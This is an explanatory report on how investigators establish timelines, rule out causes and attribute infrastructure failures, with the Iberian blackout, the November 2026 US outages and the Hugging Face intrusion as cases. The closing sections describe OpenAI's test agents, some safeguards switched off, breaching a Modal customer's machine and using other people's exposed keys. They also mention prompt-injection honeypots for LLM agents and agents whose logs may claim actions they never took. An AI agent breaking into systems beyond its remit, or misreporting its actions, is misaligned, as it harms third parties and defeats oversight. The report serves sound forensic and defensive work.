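- 12:32:57: a transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it
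- 12:33:16: solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, about 730 megawatts
- 12:33:17 to 12:33:18: wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, about 930 megawatts
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France disconnect
- 12:33:24: the Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse.

Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours (figures from the final report, as cited by Digital Substation).

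The order of events mattered to the political argument that followed. The voltage was already rising when the plants disconnected, and the grid's frequency fell after they had gone, so the inquiry concentrated on voltage control. If the frequency had fallen first, that would have pointed to too little generation.

The records were weakest for small solar installations, because grid operators do not measure most rooftop panels individually. In the minute before the Granada loss, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts. Customers may have switched on more equipment, or rooftop panels may have switched themselves off, and grid measurements cannot distinguish the two. The panel obtained data from equipment makers to fill part of the gap. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that these data showed many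 inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, disconnecting because of high voltage during certain periods that day. An AI system that controlled thousands of home batteries would be just as hard to see in the grid operator's records, so investigators would need data from whoever ran it.

Many people suspected a cyberattack on the first day, and the Spanish government initially would not rule one out. Spain's grid operator said the next day that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. The National Court nevertheless opened a preliminary inquiry into possible sabotage. In June 2025 a government commission with a separate group on digital security reported finding no evidence of an attack.

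Grid measurements can show that a plant disconnected at a certain voltage, but not whether the owner chose that setting or an intruder had changed it the week before, so investigators had to examine the control systems themselves. They would need to do the same if an AI system could have altered the settings.

### How accurate the clocks have to be

Suppose a recorder at one substation timestamps a breaker opening at exactly noon, and a recorder at another timestamps a voltage drop 3 milliseconds later. Each clock may be off by up to 2 milliseconds, so the breaker opened between 2 milliseconds before noon and 2 milliseconds after, and the voltage dropped between 1 and 5 milliseconds after noon. These ranges overlap, so the investigator cannot tell which event came first.

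Timestamps from two different clocks establish the order of events only if they differ by more than the clocks' maximum errors added together, which is 4 milliseconds in this case. Events timestamped by the same clock don't have this problem, because the clock's error shifts both timestamps equally.

An investigator can still estimate which order is more likely. If every error between −2 and +2 milliseconds is equally probable and the two clocks are independent, the chance that the drop came first is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. But that assumption needs support, because a badly installed clock may be wrong by the same amount every day. In that case, the investigator should measure the offset or leave the order open.

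Regulators limit these errors. NERC's PRC-002 standard requires disturbance recorders to stay within 2 milliseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time (Dagle, *Timing in Power*, 2018). Under the EU's MiFID II rules, a trading venue's limit depends on how fast its system handles an order (Meinberg, *MiFID II FAQ*, 2016). The US limits apply to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and options orders (CAT NMS Plan, *Clock Synchronization Assessment*, 2017). The last column below follows from the rule about adding the errors.

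| Clocks | Largest permitted error | Gap needed to order events on two such clocks |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid disturbance recorders | 2 ms | More than 4 ms |
| EU trading venues that handle an order within 1 ms | 0.1 ms | More than 0.2 ms |
| Slower EU trading venues | 1 ms | More than 2 ms |
| US exchanges | 0.1 ms | More than 0.2 ms |
| US brokers | 50 ms | More than 100 ms |
| US exchange clocks used only for manual orders | 1 s | More than 2 s |

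The limit for brokers is loose compared with the speed of automated trading. If AI agents at two brokers send sell orders 60 milliseconds apart, the brokers' timestamps cannot show which agent moved first. The exchange's clock shows which order arrived first, which is often enough to reconstruct what happened in the market, but the first order to arrive may not have been the first one sent.

Control-room data on a grid are coarser still. *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Goldstein, 2018) gives a timing requirement of one to three seconds for them. Investigators can use these data to establish what operators had on their screens, but not to order events in the final seconds of a cascade like the Iberian one.

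A precise time stamp can still be inaccurate. Better Regulation's *Compliance with the maximum divergence requirements* (2016) notes that the EU rules treat a time stamp's precision and its distance from UTC as separate requirements. A server can record microseconds from a clock that is three seconds slow, so the US industry regulator FINRA requires brokers to log the results of their clock checks, including any drift beyond the limit, and keep them for five years. For an AI agent on an ordinary cloud server, investigators may find no such record and have to estimate the clock's error from the agent's messages.

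### Where an AI system's actions would appear

An AI system could enter a blackout timeline through a change of set point, the target that a machine tries to hold, such as the voltage at a power plant. The plant's controller may be the only device that records the change, and nothing visible may happen until the grid moves away from the new target. A dispatch command, which tells a plant how much power to produce, is easier to find because the control room and the plant should both have a copy. (What else the logs need to contain is a matter for a later section.)

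A data centre can also affect a grid without anyone sending it a command. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand then disappeared at nearly the same time. The loss raised both frequency and voltage, whereas the sudden loss of a power plant, which grid operators plan for, lowers frequency. NERC's *Incident Review* warns operators that large voltage-sensitive loads can disconnect during faults that the grid otherwise handles normally.

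These customers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. Automatic switches tried repeatedly to restore the faulty line, and the nearby data centres experienced six voltage dips within 82 seconds. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) describes their protection as "3 strikes you're out", meaning that after a third dip in a short period, the equipment moves to backup power and stays there. Because the equipment follows a fixed counting rule, the switch to backup power could have happened without any decision by an AI system, even if the data centres' computers were running AI models.

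An investigator could check that explanation against the order of events. If demand fell just after the third dip, the counting rule accounts for it. If demand fell before the first dip, the investigator should look at the software that schedules the computing work, which might be an AI system. The check needs records from both the grid and the data centre. The data centre's records may not help, because, according to Power Magazine, its event log does not show the effects on the grid as a problem.

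These sudden losses of data-centre demand have grown. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, reported another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and its largest yet on 22 July 2026. The chair of its operating committee said that the July fault cleared normally and that the data centres were disconnecting too early.

### Time of issue and time of effect

A command has at least two relevant times: when a person or system issued it and when it changed the infrastructure. In the 2003 blackout, AEP asked at 15:35 for a reduction in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Such an order usually takes effect 30 to 60 minutes after it is issued, but the line failed six minutes after the request, while the operators were still discussing it. A timeline that showed only the request would make the remedy look as though it had been tried and failed.

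The delay can also make an AI system's role seem larger than it was. If an agent orders a power plant to cut its output by 300 megawatts, and the plant can change its output by only 10 megawatts a minute, the full cut takes 30 minutes.

| Time | Event | Cut so far |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:02 | Agent issues the order | 0 MW |
| 14:00:04 | Plant receives it | 0 MW |
| 14:01:10 | Plant begins to reduce output | 0 MW |
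| 14:03:10 | A nearby line fails | 20 MW |
| 14:31:10 | Plant would have completed the order | 300 MW |

An inquiry that recorded a cut of 300 megawatts at 14:00:02 would overstate the agent's effect on the line fifteenfold, because the correct figure is 20 megawatts. Investigators therefore need separate entries for the order, its receipt and the physical change, each with its own clock error. They should also record any human approval in between, because a command that waited two minutes for a supervisor's signature has a different history from one that went straight through.

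A software change can cause a failure weeks after it is made. A coding agent's faulty router configuration may have no effect until traffic reaches a certain level or a backup link comes into use. NERC's request in 2003 covered fourteen hours of one day, which suited line trips and phone calls but would miss a change that an AI system had made three weeks earlier. Investigators therefore have to work backwards from the component that failed to the last time anyone or anything altered it.

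## Ruling out causes that need no AI

Even a good timeline usually leaves several possible explanations, most of which don't involve AI. A run of outages in the United States in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to choose between them. Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday the 12th, the FAA stopped departures on Friday the 13th, and customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts on Monday the 16th. A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down in the same period. Many people blamed AI within hours, before anyone had finished investigating. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes online talk of "an AI agent doomsday".

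### Keeping a list of rival explanations

Investigators can avoid settling on one explanation too early by listing every plausible one at the start. For each, they note the evidence they would expect if it were true and the evidence that would rule it out. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, taught intelligence analysts a version of this method called analysis of competing hypotheses. He advised them to concentrate on evidence against each explanation, because evidence for one often fits the others equally well. For example, a slow network is consistent with every explanation in this table.

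| Explanation | Evidence to expect | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | Errors from one device, which fails again on a test bench | The device works normally on the bench under the same load and settings |
| Botched change | A new part, setting or software version in the system that failed | Everything matches a copy saved when the system last coped with similar conditions |
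| Overload | Traffic or demand above capacity before anything fails | Traffic stayed within capacity until after the first failure |
| Human error | An action or omission that departs from sound procedure | Complete records show that everyone followed sound procedure |
| Ordinary attack | Logins, files or traffic that nobody authorised | Complete records trace every relevant command to authorised work |
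| AI action | A command, setting or piece of code traceable to a model's output | No AI system could affect the failed component or helped to write what ran on it |

Missing evidence rules out a cause only if that cause would have left evidence in the records. If an AI agent works through an engineer's account, for example, its commands may look exactly like the engineer's there.

More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. Equipment fault, bad change and overload describe what went wrong in the system, while human error, attack and AI action describe who or what set it off. A technician, an intruder or a coding agent could each make the same bad change, so investigators who prove that such a change brought down a network still have to find out who or what made it.

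### The ground stop of 13 November

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and communications signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that the disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

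People quickly suggested that the cause was a cyberattack, the FAA's new AI planning tool SMART, or a mistake by L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecoms network. The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment".

People suspected SMART because it had launched nationwide three days earlier, but it could not send commands to the network. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) describes a system in one office near Washington that analyses about 200 streams of data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers to accept or ignore. Such a system has no obvious way to reconfigure a router in Arkansas, though its data feeds could conceivably have overloaded an old network. Traffic records can test that idea, because the excess traffic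 would have been going to or from SMART's office. The FAA's early findings pointed instead to sites in Texas and Arkansas. Denials from officials and from SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, are weaker evidence, because both had an interest in defending the $875 million system.

Organisations now introduce AI tools so often that almost any large failure will happen within days of an AI launch. Investigators also suspected the router in Arkansas because of timing, but they had other evidence that it was at fault.

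An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install the device at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the technician returned on 13 November and again could not configure it properly. The technician did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). MPR News reports that Bedford said the technician "forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The FAA put the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Modern network equipment can handle far more than that, but parts of the FAA's network use technology from the 1980s.

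### What blocking two sites established

The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed a few weeks earlier had also misbehaved. If the flood had come from elsewhere, cutting off two remote sites should have made little difference. This kind of intervention, in which someone changes one part of a system and observes whether the failure stops, usually gives better evidence than the order of events alone. The engineers chose when to act, so a recovery at that moment is less likely to be a coincidence.

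L3Harris blocked both sites, so the recovery does not show that El Dorado alone would have caused the ground stop. To establish that, investigators would need traffic records from each site or, if the blocks came at different times, a recording of how the network responded to each. Engineers in a crisis often try several repairs at once and then cannot be sure which one worked. The recovery also does not explain why the routers sent so many messages, because blocking the sites would have stopped the flood whether it came from a defective part, a wrong setting or an intruder's command.

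A laboratory test can separate some of these possibilities. Kite (2026) reported in *FAA ground stop*, two days after the ground stop, that the FAA and L3Harris were testing both routers with help from the FBI and the equipment makers Juniper and Cisco. The testers could rebuild the connection and vary one thing at a time. If the flood appears with the approved settings and a healthy fibre line, the equipment is incompatible by design. If it appears on a healthy line only with the settings the technician forced through, the installation was at fault. If it appears only when those settings are combined with a damaged line, the settings and the line were both but-for causes.

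Investigators can also compare the failed site with others that use similar equipment. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that 68 similar devices had caused no trouble, so installing the device was not enough by itself to cause a flood. The device may still have contributed, however. Bedford told Congress that the network had a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. The FAA has since switched off the relevant function on more than 60 other Juniper routers. This was a sensible precaution, but investigators can no longer use those routers to find out whether the same flood would have started elsewhere.

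### Rival accounts of one device

In its statement of 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, replied that its device, which links old telephone-style circuits to modern networks, was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. HPE also said it was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked for the software change. Cisco, which made the older routers that the FAA was replacing, did not comment.

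Duffy gave a third version on 2 December. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* quotes him calling the ground stop "our vendor's error" and describing a misconfigured router that sent data in a loop. Bedford had focused more on the faulty line and the design flaw.

These accounts conflict less than the parties' tone suggests, because a device can do exactly what its settings specify and still overwhelm an older router. The parties mainly disagree about which step to call the cause, and each company blames something outside its own product or work. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. His memo lists possible problems with pre-deployment testing, installation and network monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop* (2026).

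The installation logs could settle part of the dispute. Duffy said L3Harris had not handed them over, but the company says FAA officials began reviewing them at its headquarters on 14 November.

The same logs matter for determining whether AI was involved. None of these accounts mentions an AI system, and a technician forcing through a bad configuration is enough to explain the flood. The inspector general traced an earlier outage, which delayed 820 flights in 2009, to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris. But a technician can copy settings from an AI assistant, and the file on the router would look the same. An investigator would have to find out where the settings came from before ruling out AI. The public evidence does not support AI involvement in the ground stop, but it does not strictly exclude it.

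### Microsoft's defect from July

Microsoft has published a fuller explanation of its outage. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, blames a latent defect in Windows, meaning one that had been present without causing trouble. The defect affected a configuration used by the gateway servers for Exchange Online, the company's email service. Three operating conditions coincided on 12 November:

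- planned maintenance had reduced capacity
- traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had shifted to the email gateways
- North American traffic was at its peak.

Microsoft says the servers would normally have coped with all three at once. If that is right, the defect was a but-for cause, and overload alone does not explain the outage.

*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's preliminary report explained the defect. A July update for the gateways caused lock contention, in which parts of a program wait for one another to release a shared resource. Under heavy load, this used up a server's processing power and memory. Microsoft's load tests had missed the problem because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the contention is milder. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity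 was already out of service. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they came back, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code. This was more specific than blocking a whole site. If servers with the update can carry a load that brings down servers without it, an investigator has good reason to blame the code it changed.

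Microsoft's summary does not identify who or what wrote the July change. It is reasonable to ask whether AI did, because the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that software wrote perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in its repositories. The servers would have failed in the same way whether an engineer wrote the defect, a coding agent wrote it, or an engineer accepted an agent's suggestion. To find out which happened, investigators would need the provenance record for the change, including the code history, the reviewers' names and the logs of any coding tool. Without these records, the outage is not evidence for or against the safety of AI-written code. Even with them, people may disagree about what to blame, as they have over AI-assisted changes at Amazon.

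### Rushed patches at the banks and the NSA

The public evidence about the banks and the NSA is thinner, and much of it is second-hand. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Senator Mark Warner's office also linked botched patches to these outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to maintenance and said that the rate of patching was rising.

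These statements may not be independent. The newspaper's sources, Warner's office and Clayton could all be relying on the same briefings from the banks and the NSA, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. An organisation that has just failed its customers may also prefer to blame an unavoidable surge in repairs rather than its own poor testing.

The evidence that engineers were under pressure is better. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini notes that Bank of America said it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that teams cannot always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw during testing. These conditions make a botched patch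 more plausible at any bank, but they do not show that one caused a particular outage.

To connect AI to a bank's outage, an investigator would have to establish a chain of events:

1. An AI model found a flaw in the bank's software.
2. The bank hurried out a patch for that flaw.
3. Staff cut short tests that would have caught the problem.
4. That patch, rather than some other bug or change, brought the service down.

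The first link should be easy to check in the bank's patch records. If the failed patch repaired a flaw that a person had reported two years earlier, investigators could make only the weaker claim that AI-found flaws had kept the testers too busy. Even if every link is confirmed, people decided how fast to patch and how much to test, so the AI system would only have helped create the conditions for the outage.

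Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had nothing to do with using AI to write or ship code. She said they were cascading failures, which have happened for decades. But "cascading" describes how a failure spreads, and a rushed patch could still have started one.

### What officials ruled out

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, made three statements in six days that seemed contradictory. On 13 November he said there was no indication that SMART was linked to the ground stop. On 16 November he told Fox News that "one guy in the tech industry" had blamed "SI", the Trump administration's term for AI, and added, "That kind of makes sense to me." On 18 November he told a House committee he was "98 percent confident" that the outages had nothing to do with adversaries hacking American systems.

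All three statements could be true, because one concerns a planning tool, another concerns AI programs that write code, and the third concerns foreign hackers. In his testimony, Mullin did not withdraw what he had said on television. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the theory he passed on, in which AI programs write code and then fix their own work, and each fix causes further changes that older systems cannot keep up with. The theory is specific enough to test, because it predicts a burst of automated changes shortly before each failure. It fits poorly with the ground stop, which followed a technician's work on one device, and with the Microsoft outage, which involved a change made in July.

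The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told the same hearing that there was no indication of malicious cyber activity in any of the incidents. Clayton made the narrower claim that the outages were not an orchestrated attack by a foreign actor (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). If Raia was right, investigators can rule out cyberattacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. They still have to consider an AI agent that was doing authorised maintenance, or a coding tool that wrote a faulty update, because neither would leave signs of an intruder.

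The opposite mistake is to assume that a person was behind every intrusion, which the Hugging Face incident disproves.

### Could the outages have been a coincidence?

The number of outages gives little reason to look for a common cause. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about websites and apps, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week ending 16 November, its highest weekly total in a year. But it recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, down from a typical five. Many people noticed these failures because the services were very large.

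Clusters of outages also occur by chance more often than people expect. If major outages occur independently at an average of five every 30 days, about 11 percent of weeks will have three or more. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies".

Given this calculation, the cluster is not evidence of a shared cause, but the outages could still be related. For example, heavy patching could have contributed to two of them in a month when other causes produced fewer outages than usual. Investigators have to examine each outage separately and then check whether the same update, supplier or AI system appears in more than one.

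### A finished inquiry into AT&T's outage

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, has investigated a comparable failure. On 22 February 2024, AT&T's mobile network went down nationwide for at least 12 hours, blocking more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to the emergency number 911. Some people suspected a cyberattack. Two strong solar flares in the preceding hours, which others blamed, were an unlikely cause. Flares disrupt radio on the daylit side of the Earth, and the outage began in the middle of the American night. Verizon and T-Mobile, which the same flares should have affected, also said their networks were working normally.

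The FCC published its findings that July. An AT&T employee had added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network during overnight maintenance. Within minutes the network went into a protective mode that disconnected every device. AT&T undid the change in about two hours, but millions of phones then tried to reconnect at once and overwhelmed the systems that register them.

Undoing a faulty change may not restore service if the failure has set off a self-sustaining overload. An investigator who expects service to return as soon as the cause is removed could therefore wrongly rule out that change. Recovery after a change is undone is stronger evidence that the change caused the failure than continued failure is evidence that it didn't.

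The FCC also examined why the error reached the network. It found that nobody had done the peer review that AT&T's procedures required, that testing before and after the installation was inadequate, and that the company had too few controls on changes to its core network. Reporters and officials could not have learned most of this in the first week, and the inquiries into the November 2026 outages have not yet published findings this detailed.

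In 2024, investigators could establish who made the change by tracing it to an employee. If the same outage happened today, they would also have to ask whether the employee had used an AI tool to prepare the configuration, and they would need the tool's records to check the answer.

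## Identifying the AI system and who ran it

Once investigators have traced a failure to a particular command or change, they have to find out who or what was behind it. Cyberattack investigators have long done this, usually when the attackers are trying to stay hidden. They first identify the machine that sent the command, then the account or operator using that machine, and finally the organisation responsible.

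Suppose a substation receives an order to open a circuit breaker. The substation's log shows that the order came from the network address of a server at a cloud company. The cloud company's records show which customer rented the server and which login started the session. The login belongs to a maintenance contractor's AI agent, so the contractor appears to be responsible, unless somebody stole the login. The evidence for each step comes from a different company, and a mistake in one step carries into the later ones. An investigator who is 90 percent sure of each of the three steps, assuming the earlier ones are correct, is only about 73 percent sure of the whole chain.

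### Two models of attribution

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2015) describes attribution as work on three levels. Technical analysts establish how the attack happened, others combine these findings with wider intelligence to work out what the attack was, and senior decision-makers judge who was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, rather than simply possible or impossible, and that it depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have, and how careful the attacker was.

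Analysts often organise the evidence with the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It treats every step of an intrusion as a link between an adversary, a capability (the tools and techniques), the infrastructure that delivers it, and a victim. An analyst who knows one of these uses it to look for another. For example, a server address in the victim's logs may lead to other attacks that used the same server, and the attacker behind one of those may already be known.

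The Diamond Model also distinguishes the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. An AI agent can take the operator's place, and there may be no customer.

### A forged signature at the Winter Olympics

Malware later named Olympic Destroyer took down the organisers' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Security firms soon found that it resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

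The best evidence that North Korea was behind Olympic Destroyer was a hidden record that some programming tools add to a finished program, listing the tools that built it. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then compared the record with Olympic Destroyer's code and found that the code came from newer tools than the record listed. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators.

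*The Untold Story of the 2018 Olympics Cyberattack* (Greenberg, 2019) describes how Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security firm FireEye, set aside the destructive program and followed the attackers' infrastructure. He started from booby-trapped documents connected to the attack and reached a web address that hackers had used against US state election boards in 2016. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, with crimes that included the Olympic attack.

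Investigators should give less weight to a clue that would be easy to plant, however exact the match. An attacker can easily copy a detail in a file, but faking years of connections between servers, documents and earlier victims is much harder. Most of the traces an AI agent leaves behind are easy to plant, since anyone can paste a model's typical phrasing into a script.

### Disagreement over the Polish attack

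Investigators can also disagree when nobody has planted false evidence. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and security software at the heat and power plant blocked a program meant to wipe its computers.

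The security firm ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group behind Olympic Destroyer, because the wiping program resembled Sandworm's earlier ones. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, named a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reached a different conclusion in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). It considered the similarity in the code too general to establish who wrote it, and gave more weight to the servers and network devices the attackers had used. These matched a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the US government links to the FSB, a separate Russian agency.

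Both sides could be right, for instance if one group broke in and passed its access to another. They also agree on the country, which may be all a government needs to respond. An investigator can be confident about one level of attribution but undecided about the level below, and should give a separate confidence for each.

CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written part of a second wiping program, which the attackers used at the manufacturing company. That would not make an AI system the attacker, because people could still have chosen the target and started the program. But having a model write new code for each attack would make a group harder to identify by ESET's method, which relies on the resemblances left when groups reuse and adapt their own code.

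### Person, script or AI agent

When an AI system may be involved, investigators have to determine whether they are dealing with a script, a person or an AI agent. A script follows steps fixed in advance. A person chooses each step but works slowly and needs sleep. An AI agent also chooses its steps, but it works far faster than a person and at any hour. Many attacks combine the three. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found some attackers using AI to write malicious code and others using it to run criminal campaigns on a larger scale. When attackers use AI to write the code, the victim's logs may show only an ordinary program.

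Investigators usually look at tempo first. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left about 17,600 recoverable actions. They stretch over four and a half days, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, which makes an average of one every 22 seconds. (The two and a half days that The Decoder gave fit only the later part, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Dividing all 17,600 actions by that shorter period gives one every twelve seconds, which overstates the average pace.) A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

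| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Average gap if spread over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 23 seconds |
| 10 | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 | 1,130 | 76 seconds |

No one person could choose and type a new command every eleven seconds for a whole day, but a script could easily do it, and so could a large team. A tempo like this is therefore stronger evidence against a lone human than for an AI agent. High speed over a short period is even weaker evidence of an agent. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that the security firm Sysdig called "AI-agent-led", in which the attacker went from a public notebook server to a stolen database in under an hour. A skilled person with prepared scripts might be able to do that too.

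The timing of activity also used to help analysts guess where attackers lived, because people tend to work office hours. An AI agent's busy periods depend instead on when somebody started it and how much computing time it had.

The pattern of failed attempts is more useful for telling an agent from a script. A simple script that fails will stop or repeat the same step, while an agent reads the error message and tries something different within seconds. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the hack failed. Hugging Face's engineers noted how quickly an AI agent can replace a failed approach with a new one. They also found the agents oddly cautious, because the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

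Agents may also leave text behind, including prompts and comments on their own progress. SANS, a security training organisation, says Hugging Face's responders had to work through events full of agent monologues and of benchmark code that looked like malware. Such material strongly suggests that a language model was involved, and benchmark code suggests that somebody was testing one. But an agent may describe actions it never took, so investigators should check each claim in a monologue against the logs of the machine it supposedly affected.

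Even an accurate test for AI agents will mostly produce false alarms if agents are rare. Suppose agents carry out 20 of every 1,000 intrusions, and a test catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 19 agents and 49 people or scripts, so only 28 percent of its alarms will be correct. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov set up decoy servers containing hidden instructions that a language model would be likely to follow, and timed the responses. They identified eight possible AI agents in some eight million attack attempts. The share is surely higher now, but an investigator still needs an estimate of it before relying on a test.

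### Which model, and whose account

Model fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from its outputs, works well in laboratory tests. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Tamas Bisztray and colleagues (2025) reported 95.4 percent accuracy in identifying which of five models had written a C program. If the system is still running, investigators can question it directly. *LLMmap*, a method from Dario Pasquini and colleagues (2024), distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy using as few as eight questions.

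These error rates do not apply directly to a real failure. The researchers had whole texts or programs, while an agent in a control network may leave only a few short commands. More seriously, the classifier in these tests has to choose from a list of known models. If the true model is not on the list, the classifier may name the wrong one with high confidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents running an unreleased research model did most of the work, and no outsider had samples of its output for comparison.

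A correct fingerprint identifies only the model. The best evidence of who ran it is usually the developer's account records, which can link a prompt to a login, a payment method and a network address. Anthropic used such records to study 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only accounts that Anthropic had detected, so it doesn't measure how many Anthropic missed.

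Account records may not show who ran the system. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, on private hardware without an account. Someone may also have stolen the account holder's password. Investigators therefore need to match the developer's records with the infrastructure operator's. If an agent is prompted to change a setting two seconds before that setting changes, and the login and network address match in both sets of records, coincidence is very unlikely.

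### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days after the attack ended. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, based on more than 17,000 recorded events from many short-lived machines. Hugging Face could not identify the model, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. The attack actually came from an AI developer's own test with some safeguards switched off, a possibility the disclosure did not list.

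Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later summary, according to which its engineers retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with records from Hugging Face's platform. Much of the material was encrypted, and the engineers deciphered most of it with an open-weight Chinese model run on their own computers. They used this model because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked their requests.

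All this evidence showed what the agents did at Hugging Face, but little of it identified who was running them. The usual steps of tracing the outside machine and the accounts to their owners would have led investigators to victims. The agents had broken into the machine, which belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The accounts they used at Hugging Face belonged to real users whose access keys had been exposed on the internet.

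OpenAI found the connection almost by accident. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about the company's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among files that their agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys because somebody had used them in the attack.

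According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an internal OpenAI server and the same storage account that OpenAI's staff had just examined. A shared access key would have been weak evidence by itself, since different attackers can find the same exposed key. A match on all three is much harder to explain as the work of an unrelated attacker.

OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. This changed the Diamond Model analysis as follows.

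| Corner | Known publicly on 16 July | Established later |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Part of Hugging Face's production systems | Also four accounts on four other services |
| Infrastructure | Short-lived machines and public online services | A Modal customer's machine and other people's accounts, reached from OpenAI's test environment |
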